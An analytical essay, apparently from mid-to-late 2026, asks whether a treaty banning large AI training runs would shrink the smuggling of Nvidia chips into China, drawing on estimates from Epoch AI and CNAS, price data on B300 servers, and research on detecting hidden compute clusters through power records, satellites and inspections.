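# Would outlawing AI training shrink the black market for AI chips?

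## What export controls and a training ban each make illegal

AI chips are processors designed for the huge amounts of arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs. Developers use them for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful ones out of China with export controls, which forbid selling or shipping a good to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Chips still get through. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced routes that involve Southeast Asian middlemen, Chinese universities and a $4.6 billion chip importer. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a very wide margin of error.

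Unlike export controls, a training ban would make it illegal for everyone it covers to train AI models above a set amount of computation, wherever they got their chips. People who fear that AI will escape human control have proposed such bans. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post in favour of regulating chips, grants that prohibition can provoke dangerous kinds of evasion, and gives the cocaine cartels as an example. If chips followed the same pattern, a training ban would enlarge the black market it has to suppress. But a ban would also make an illegal chip much less useful to most of the people who now want one, which would tend to shrink that market. Since no country has adopted a training ban, any answer has to rest on chip smuggling as it is today, the effects of earlier bans on other goods, and economic reasoning.

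### One buyer under two laws

A software company in Shenzhen might buy a thousand smuggled H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. Somebody would have broken American law to get them there, but the company could then install them in an ordinary data center, take power from the grid, advertise for engineers and sell access to whatever it trains. Kondi worked partly from Chinese government records, which suggests that some real buyers make little effort to hide.

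Now suppose China has joined a treaty against large training runs and written it into its criminal law. The company can register its chips, let inspectors check how they are used, and give up training anything large. If it wants to train a large model, it has to keep the cluster off the register and stay hidden for as long as the chips run, whereas the smuggler's work ends with the delivery. The electricity bill, the cooling plant, the engineers and the customers could each lead the police to the company.

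The table shows who commits an offence under each law. The right-hand column is based on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and applies if a state has made the treaty national law.

| | Export control | Training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Offence to sell to a barred country or buyer without a licence | Offence to sell outside the treaty's tracking system |
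| Carrier | Offence to ship or re-export without a licence | Offence to move chips without prior approval |
| Owner | Usually no offence in the owner's own country | Offence to keep a cluster above the size limit outside a monitored facility |
| Operator | Usually no offence in the operator's own country | Offence to train above the limit, or just below it without approval; running existing models stays legal |

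The export-control column covers only the simplest case. US export regulations also forbid people to buy, store or use a chip they know was exported illegally. A company inside China faces little risk from that rule unless it has staff or assets abroad, or its own government decides to help enforce it.

Washington's more recent rules still regulate buyers mainly by placing duties on the chipmaker. Astral Codex Ten lists several that took effect in January 2026: chipmakers must run bank-style identity checks on their customers, show that those customers check their own customers, and certify the physical security of the customers' sites. Rules from the same month also opened a legal route to China for selected chips. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the conditions are that the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing.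 A decision in Washington can therefore change whether a given chip counts as smuggled without changing how useful it is to a buyer in China.

### The MIRI draft and Plan A

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed text of a training ban, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI that outperforms humans at every mental task would probably kill everyone, so they want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop its development, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

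The draft treaty limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A stricter ceiling of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of them are already public and can't be recalled. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24.

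Inspectors can't see a training run in a building that nobody has declared, so the draft also regulates the hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents" for other kinds of chips) must be in a monitored facility, which is a registered data center whose chips inspectors can check. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast link between them or work together on a task, so an owner can't avoid the rule by splitting them between racks. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

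Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the threshold partly because training on so few is slow. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit on retraining older models is easier to break, because the same 16 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. An operator could therefore train illegally under a ban using chips it bought and keeps legally, without going to the black market.

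Much stays lawful under the draft treaty. Private companies keep their chips and may keep running existing models on them. The treaty's technical body can exempt work on applications such as medicine and self-driving cars. Sales between member states, which the draft calls Parties, carry a presumption of approval. A company in a member state that wants chips to run a chatbot can therefore buy them legally, which removes one of the main reasons for smuggling. Chips already obtained illegally could also be brought under control. Owners of large clusters have 120 days to place them under monitoring, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could pay people to hand chips over.

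Sales to states outside the treaty, by contrast, carry a presumption of denial. The ban therefore includes its own export control. A buyer in a non-party state would be in roughly the same position as the company in Shenzhen is today, able to run smuggled chips without breaking local law. However, the draft lets other states respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a facility.

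The draft treaty would bind governments, and each would have to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from carrying out banned training. The sentence for an illegal training run would depend mostly on national law. The draft also bars members from funding, hosting or supplying chips for prohibited AI research, so a supplier could face charges beyond those for an unlicensed sale.

Other proposals would control chips just as closely but leave developers much freer. Under Plan A, the main proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, buyers would need permission to resell, and eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training new models inside the monitored sites, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together,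 as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. A laboratory that wants to build a better general model has a lawful way to do it under Plan A and almost none under the MIRI draft, so Plan A should leave fewer developers with a reason to hide. It might give a few companies that depend on trade secrets a new reason. Sites that train frontier models would have to publish their architectures and training methods, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project's forecasters expect governments to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% that a determined state could conceal.

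### What a buyer would pay

How much a ban cuts demand depends on what an illegal chip is still worth to the person buying it. Willingness to pay is the most that a buyer would give for one chip, after counting the costs and risks of using it. A simple formula captures most of what matters:

W = (1 − q)·m·e·V − c − q·F

- W is the buyer's willingness to pay for one chip.
- V is the chip's value to someone who can use it openly.
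- m is the share of that value that an illegal user can realize. A company that cannot advertise its model will earn less from it.
- e is the share of useful computation left after hiding, for instance if the owner runs the chips slowly to keep the power draw down.
- q is the chance of getting caught.
- c is the concealment cost per chip.
- F is the penalty per chip.

The buyer pays for the chip and the hiding place whether or not the authorities find the cluster. With probability 1 − q they don't find it, and the chip yields m·e·V. With probability q they do, and the buyer gets nothing from the chip and also pays F. W is the price at which the buyer expects to break even.

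For the company in Shenzhen under export controls, q, c and F are close to zero and m and e are close to one, so W is close to V. A smuggled chip is worth nearly as much to it as a legal one. If the same company hides from a training ban, q, c and F are all likely to rise and m and e are both likely to fall, which would lower W.

They do not hit every buyer equally. The chance of escape and the two shares, m and e, scale V down in proportion. Concealment and penalties take off a more or less fixed sum, whatever the chip is worth. A buyer has any reason to pay at all only if

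m·e·V > (c + q·F) / (1 − q)

and anyone whose V is too low to clear that bar leaves the market, even if a smuggler offers the chip for free. A start-up looking for cheap computation would probably go. A buyer who puts an enormous value on one particular model might hardly notice the fixed costs. On this reasoning a ban changes who is buying as well as how many buyers there are, and the ones who stay are the ones who want the chips most.

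The formula's most important simplification is its assumption that a caught buyer gains nothing. A raid might come after the training run has finished, when the owner has already copied the model and moved it elsewhere. Buyers who expect this would pay more than W. The formula also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, so executives who dread prison would pay less than W. It prices chips one at a time, although a thousand chips in one place are worth far more for training than a thousand scattered ones, and are probably easier to find. The assumption that m is below one can also fail, because if nobody else is allowed to train, the only owner of a new model might earn more from it than an open user would have earned in a crowded market.

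The formula also leaves out legal alternatives. Under the MIRI draft, a company in a member state can lawfully buy chips for inference. Even if its W for a smuggled chip is positive, it might still buy from a licensed dealer unless the smuggler's price is low enough to make up for the trouble. W therefore overstates such a company's demand for smuggled chips. It is more accurate for a buyer set on a prohibited training run, who has no licensed dealer to buy from.

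### Three meanings of "the black market"

People who predict that a ban would make the black market bigger or smaller may be talking about different quantities. One is the number of chips diverted from legal channels, which most estimates of today's smuggling try to measure. The research group Epoch AI uses both allegations of diversion and the volumes that dealers in China handle, because someone must divert and resell every smuggled chip. A second quantity is the money that smugglers earn, which affects who enters the trade and how much they can spend on bribes. A third is the chance that someone assembles a cluster large enough, and hides it for long enough, to train the kind of model that the ban exists to prevent. Nobody can count the third, but it matters most to anyone who wants a ban on safety grounds.

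A ban could reduce the number of chips smuggled while raising smugglers' revenue or the risk of a dangerous cluster. If it halved the number of chips sold and tripled the price of each, revenue would rise by 50%. The chance of a dangerous cluster depends more on how many chips end up with one owner than on how many are sold. By the arithmetic of Scher and colleagues, 5,000 H100s in one building would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days. If the same chips were split into separate lots of 16, each lot would need two years to reach that total. Small owners could try to pool their machines over the internet, but Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful training run of that kind at about 0.1% of frontier scale. If the trade shrank from 100,000 chips spread over hundreds of ordinary firms to 5,000 chips held by one determined buyer, smuggling statistics would show a 95% fall, but the trade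 could well be more dangerous.

It is uncertain how large a cluster must be to be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues leave a margin by setting the 10^24 limit below the level at which they expect trouble. A run ten times larger than the limit would take those 5,000 chips a little over three weeks. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was, which is why their draft restricts research as well as training. If research continued at that pace despite the ban, smuggling would have to fall by two thirds a year just to hold steady the number of dangerous clusters that each year's smuggled chips could supply.

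## The smuggled-chip trade when buyers can run chips openly

Nobody registers smuggled chips, so estimates of the trade scale up from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. According to the latest estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Epoch is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity, and the highest would be more than half. Almost none of these buyers had to hide what they were running, so the estimate gives a rough idea of how many chips people will buy illegally when they can run them openly.

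### How the estimates were made

Epoch made two counts, one of diverted chips and one of dealers' sales. The first adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025 and comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, the $4.6 billion importer that C4ADS also investigated. Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia later found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may not be in China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them are.

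Epoch then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment matters most and has the weakest support. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of the trade is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. This method gives a median of 530,000.

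The second count multiplies the number of dealers by what each one sells. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch assumed that a typical dealer handles between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. That gives a median of 700,000 chips and an upper bound of 2.3 million. The published estimate combines the two counts and gives more weight to the first.

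CNAS's earlier estimate, a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, also extrapolates from cases reported in the press. Its model simulates how many front companies and resellers there might be and how much each might order, and the plausible results range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for 2024 is close, at 169,000 chips, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure. If the press had badly misjudged the dealers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

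Epoch's figures also show the trade moving to more powerful chips. The number of chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, but their combined capacity tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity is a better measure than chip count of the potential for large training runs. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and they stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest price rises.

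### Selling, repairing and renting in the open

Some of the trade is easy to find. In a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. Sellers who gave a stock figure claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for loose cards. Taken at face value, those figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

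CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), suggests one reason. It followed a trader who flew to Shenzhen to buy servers with the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale there. The trader heard that someone with stock was staying at a hotel, and found forty or fifty middlemen waiting outside, none of whom had a server to sell. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade, and many passed on offers they had heard from others. One server can therefore appear in many advertisements, and some advertised servers do not exist.

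Real chips are on sale too. Steve Burke, who edits the hardware review site Gamers Nexus, spent about three weeks in East Asia tracing the trade for the site's *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In ChinaTalk's interview *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Burke said he began by searching for restricted products on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, and found them everywhere. One shopkeeper in China did not know which of the cards in stock were banned, and did not understand how a product anyone could buy on the market could be banned. Burke never felt in danger from the traders. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, contrasted chips with fentanyl, which American police pursue in the United States, where people use it. Once a chip has left the United States, nobody in the country that receives it has much reason to look for it.

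Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia chips is legal in China, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). But Caijing warns that anyone who arranges the sale, payment or transport of smuggled servers could count as an accomplice to smuggling. By autumn 2026, dealers in the newest machines dealt with strangers through middlemen for fear that someone would report them, and one warehouse made visitors leave their phones outside. Sellers were generally more cautious than buyers.

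Once a buyer has the chips, ordinary businesses will service them. Reuters found about a dozen companies repairing restricted Nvidia chips. One, which advertised its 256-server test room on social media, could repair up to 500 AI chips a month, and another could repair 200. They mostly fixed H100s, and the first charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. People in the industry said a chip usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, the two companies would be looking after roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips if they were fully booked, including some A100s, an older model, that arrived lawfully before the controls began. The repair trade is good evidence against Nvidia's claim that using restricted products without its support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

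Owners can also rent their chips out. A former investment banker told Caijing that he and friends had built a data center in Guizhou, a province in south-west China, and leased all of it to a large internet company. It has about 512 machines with H200s, 64 with B300s and 128 with H100s, and it runs at full capacity. If each machine holds the usual eight chips, the site has more than 5,600. For comparison, 5,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in under three days. The owner's only regret was not buying more servers while they were cheap. Another site became public through its financing. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported restricted chips in a data center tied to a $14 million loan.

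Repairers, tenants and lenders all learn a cluster's location and rough size, and under a training ban any of them could report it.

### Who buys, and what for

Universities and research institutes leave the clearest records because many of them buy through public tenders. In procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found that such buyers had acquired at least 56 restricted chips, and that most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Beihang University, which does aerospace and defence research, bought a workstation with four. Reuters found more buyers in a review of over 100 tenders and academic papers,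 according to NDTV's *Explained*. Some universities publicize such equipment to attract researchers, and a Beijing professor said that their lab had eight H200s, according to SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*.

The MIRI draft would not cover several of these purchases because they are too small. A laboratory with eight A100s is well under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so it could keep them without registering, provided it had no other large machines in the same building. A ban would do little to reduce this kind of demand, but there would also be little reason to reduce it.

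Companies buy in much larger lots. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that firms ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s by an electrical appliance maker, which was probably not building a frontier model. By contrast, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched". Some of the chips sold in China may leave the country, since a Shenzhen dealer also claims to have Russian and Iranian customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

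It is harder to find out how the chips are used after delivery, but several signs suggest that Chinese developers train on restricted hardware. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, in Chinese AI models. An analyst at the consultancy Omdia told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies still use the latest Nvidia chips for training. By CNAS's count, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. None of this proves smuggling, because a developer could have rented the same chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed until late 2026.

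From 2024 Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20, designed to comply with the export controls and suited mainly to inference. Industry sources told Reuters that firms training large models would probably prefer the banned H100. Buyers who only wanted to run a chatbot could legally buy the H20 for much of this period, so those who paid smugglers were probably more interested in training than the average Chinese chip buyer. But the H100 is also good for inference, and the H20 was not always on sale.

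CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity and about 6% of the inference capacity that China acquired in 2024. Both figures measure what the chips could do, and the same chips count towards both. Nobody has published an estimate of how smuggled chips are divided between training and inference in practice. A forecast of how a training ban would affect smuggling depends heavily on that division, because only the buyers who run finished models could switch to lawful chips.

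### The price of a B300 server

In 2024 Chinese data centers rented out Nvidia chips for less than American ones did, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. But the hardware itself cost more to buy in China. Epoch estimates that smugglers charged up to twice the manufacturer's price in 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s cost a little over 3 million yuan, or about $420,000.

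Prices for its successor, a server with eight B300s, rose sharply in 2026. Caijing collected quotes from dealers in Shenzhen for April, September and October. The June figure comes from the technology site 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). The November prices come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The last price is from the *South China Morning Post*, as relayed in 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

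| 2026 | Price in China of a server with eight B300s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($0.8 to $1.0 million) | Caijing |
| June | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 快科技 |
| September | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | Caijing |
| 10 October | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | Caijing |
| Early November | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
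| Early December | $3 million | 方 |

The size of the premium depends on the US price used for comparison. 快科技 gives a US retail price of about $400,000, and Caijing gives a factory price of about $550,000. Ferreira puts the November markup at five to six times, which implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000. With any of these prices, the premium is far higher than the one Epoch recorded for 2025.

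These are also asking prices for immediate delivery. Buyers willing to wait paid much less. A contract from 8 September priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, while dealers that month wanted more than 15 million for immediate delivery. The discount compensates the buyer for the risk that officials seize the server on the way or that the seller breaks the contract. One trader told Caijing that a seller who has agreed to deliver at 7 million yuan and can now get 13 million elsewhere can pay a 30% penalty, 2.1 million, and still be 3.9 million better off. The quotes that reach journalists come from the retail end of the market, where buyers want servers quickly. Large customers may be paying different prices, since the better-connected suppliers only take orders for 128 servers or more.

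Even so, they give some indication of what the chips are worth to buyers who don't have to hide them. If some companies really do pay $3 million for a server, it must be worth at least that to them, or about $375,000 per chip. In the United States, the rent for a B300 fell to $7.19 an hour in late November. If that is the rate for one chip, an eight-chip server rented out every hour of the year would bring in about $500,000. At that rate, a $3 million server would take six years to pay for itself, before electricity and repairs, while one bought at the American factory price would take about 13 months.

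Buyers in China must therefore expect to earn much more than American rents, want the chips for their own projects that they value more highly, or hope to resell them. Speculation is a real possibility, since prices were climbing every week and many participants had no use for a server themselves. To the extent that speculators set the price, it overstates what the chips are worth to the people who run them.

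If the price does reflect real use, a ban would have to greatly reduce what buyers are willing to pay to deter them. A company that would pay $3 million today would still pay the $550,000 factory price even if concealment and the risk of punishment cut the amount it would pay by four fifths. But much of the premium exists because Chinese companies cannot buy the chips lawfully, and the MIRI draft would remove that obstacle for companies that only want to run finished models.

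The premium is a much weaker guide to the number of chips sold. Suppose ten firms each want one server. The most eager would pay $3 million, the next $2.8 million, and so on down to $1.2 million. If smugglers deliver eight servers, the price will settle at about $1.6 million, which is the most the eighth firm will pay. If they deliver only two, it will settle at about $2.8 million. But the price would also reach $2.8 million if all eight servers arrived and every firm were willing to pay $1.2 million more. A big premium can therefore occur whether the trade is collapsing or booming, and there is no estimate of volume for 2026 that could settle which happened.

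### Beijing's curbs on Nvidia imports

In 2025 and 2026 the Chinese government turned against Nvidia imports, which partly tests what happens when the buyers' own state disapproves of the trade. Its cyberspace regulator had already called some American chips a security risk and asked whether they contained back doors. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 Washington opened a legal route for the stronger H200, but capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese officials saw the offer as a way to make money from old technology and keep China dependent on it, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance wanted to buy. 快科技 reported that by June Beijing was tightening its supervision of the high-end chip trade and steering companies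 towards Chinese chips.

Companies kept buying. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, called the policy a failure and put the black-market price of a Blackwell server at $1.1 million, double the original cost. Older servers also became more expensive. Those with A100s, a five-year-old chip, tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

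Prices rose even though the buyers' government objected, but this is weak evidence against the idea that a ban would shrink demand, because other factors were also pushing prices up, many of them on the supply side. 快科技 named the American campaign against indirect imports as the main cause of the June rise. Prosecutors had charged people in several large smuggling cases, and Washington had made clear that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence too. James cited both the smuggling crackdown and a freeze at customs. All of these make chips harder to deliver without reducing demand for them. The jump in A100 prices fits a shortage of newer chips, because companies that could not get a B300 would have bid for whatever was left.

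Beijing's measures probably lowered demand for smuggled chips by steering companies towards Chinese ones, but also raised it by blocking lawful H20s and discouraging lawful H200s, which left companies that still wanted Nvidia hardware with fewer places to go. Events in 2025 suggest that the increase in demand from losing a lawful supply can be large. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). When Washington allowed the H20 again, demand on the black market seemed to fall, according to Epoch. It is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing stepped in. The apparent fall is the best evidence in the chip trade that a lawful supply draws customers away from smugglers,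 but it covers only a few months and rests on impressions of demand rather than a count of sales.

Rents help separate the effects of supply and demand in the last part of the price rise. On 16 November 2026 a new American rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Nvidia had already been pressing its cloud partners to keep most of their capacity for customers outside China. Within about two weeks, B300 rents inside China had risen by nearly 10%, while American rents had fallen by about 7% since October. The number of chips installed in China can't have changed much in that time, so most of the increase must have come from demand, as companies that had lost access to chips abroad looked for replacements at home. The much larger rise in server prices between April and October has no such clean comparison, and tighter supply and growing demand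 probably both contributed.

The new rule may also have freed up some chips. According to Stan, thousands of B300s went on sale after it took effect, perhaps because foreign data centers had lost their Chinese tenants. Yet by early December, dealers in Shenzhen told the *South China Morning Post* that they had no B300s left and were offering H200s, H100s and even A100s instead. Either the extra B300s had not reached Shenzhen or they had sold quickly.

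Beijing did not make it a crime to run the chips. The curbs made smuggled chips harder to obtain but hardly changed their value once installed, so the curbs can't show how buyers would respond if training itself became illegal. They do show that official disapproval is not enough to stop companies from buying, at least when it doesn't extend to running the chips.

There are signs that demand for smuggled chips will eventually fall even without a training ban. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. They still want to train models and have found another supplier for part of what they need. A training ban would close off that option too, because it would apply to clusters of Huawei chips as well as clusters of B300s. A company that wanted to keep training large models would have to hide whichever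 chips it used.

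## What it costs to keep a cluster hidden

A chip smuggler takes the main risk once, at the border, but under a training ban the owner of an unregistered cluster would be at risk every day it ran. The chips draw power, give off heat and break down, and everyone who knows about them has to keep quiet for months or years. In the formula for willingness to pay, having to hide the cluster raises q, the chance of getting caught, and c, the concealment cost, and lowers e, the share of useful computation left. Nobody has yet had to hide a cluster from a training ban, so estimates of all three come from engineering calculations and from cases in which power companies caught people hiding other things.

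### Detection by size

Large clusters are much harder to hide than small ones. Scher and colleagues think a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000. They leave smaller sites to domestic authorities, who can demand declarations, read sales records and send in the police. They are unsure how easy it would be to find 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their plan for bringing existing clusters under monitoring therefore starts with the largest.

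| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by | Most useful tools for domestic authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, sting operations |
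| Just over 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations |

A small cluster is harder to find, but it has to run for much longer to do the same work, which gives the authorities more time to look.

Satellites become unreliable for finding clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A 10,000-chip site uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. In a test the paper cites, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images recognized every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

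That is a small sample, and the owners in it were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are trying to hide them. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they count on intelligence agencies, whose abilities are not public. Public maps are certainly incomplete. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many data centers are below 100 megawatts, and that these are less likely to be reported and could add up to a lot of computing power. But a ban would require owners to declare what they have, which they don't have to do now.

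### Power records and random visits

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an H100 server uses about one kilowatt per chip and that cooling adds about 60%. Sixteen chips would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A site with 5,000 chips would draw about 8 megawatts. Satellite images might miss a site that size, but it would be obvious to the power company.

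A cluster also runs day and night, whereas a typical business averages only about half its peak power. Parshall looked at 796 buildings that draw more than 50 kilowatts on average and found only six whose average stayed above 90% of their peak in a typical month. If these buildings are representative, investigators searching for large, steady loads would get a short list.

Power companies have found similar loads before. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 chips would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at around 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

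These cases show that a utility can find loads of the right size, but not that it would find an AI cluster whose owner pays the bill. Such a cluster wouldn't leave the gap in the utility's accounts that theft does. Access to the records may also be a problem, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued over the searches in Sacramento.

Some lawful businesses, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges, also use a lot of power around the clock, so inspectors would have to visit the buildings on their list. Random visits work best against an operator with many sites. If inspectors visit 2% of the candidate buildings, they have a 98% chance of missing any one hidden site and a 13% chance of missing all 100 sites of an operator who has that many. Parshall estimates that if an operator spread a 10^26 FLOP run over the smallest sites, fewer than 3,000 visits a year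 in the United States would give a 95% chance of finding part of it within two years. By comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

A smaller run needs fewer sites, so random visits are less likely to catch it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the estimate rises to about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 on less favourable assumptions. The MIRI draft's limit is ten times lower, so random visits alone would probably miss most runs just above it. Parshall's figures also assume that inspectors recognize a cluster every time they enter the right building.

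### Registers and informers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that governments should focus on tracking chips and rely less on searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the chips. Under the MIRI draft, each state would keep a register of the chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner's report that a thousand chips had burned out would not be enough.

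Registers are least useful for chips that have already been smuggled. A manufacturer's sales records may lead only to a front company, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that the records end this way for hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in China. Scher and colleagues want the police to monitor the black market as well, including the repair shops, and to run stings with officers posing as buyers or sellers. Even a few stings might make the owner of a hidden cluster hesitate to buy spare chips from a stranger.

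The draft also provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to approve each one, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. These inspections might be enough to investigate a government that other members suspect of cheating, but finding private clusters would depend on each country's own police and inspectors.

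People who work on a hidden cluster may be more likely than any sensor to expose it. The draft would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report one, and offer them and their families asylum. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to check on a country that governments could use before the technical methods are ready. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, since this depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

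### A small risk every month

If the authorities have a 3% chance of finding a cluster in any given month, the chance that it stays hidden for 24 months is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so q is 52%. With a monthly risk of 1%, the owner would have a 79% chance of lasting two years, and with a monthly risk of 10%, an 8% chance. A smuggler who faces a 3% risk only once, at the border, has a 97% chance of getting through.

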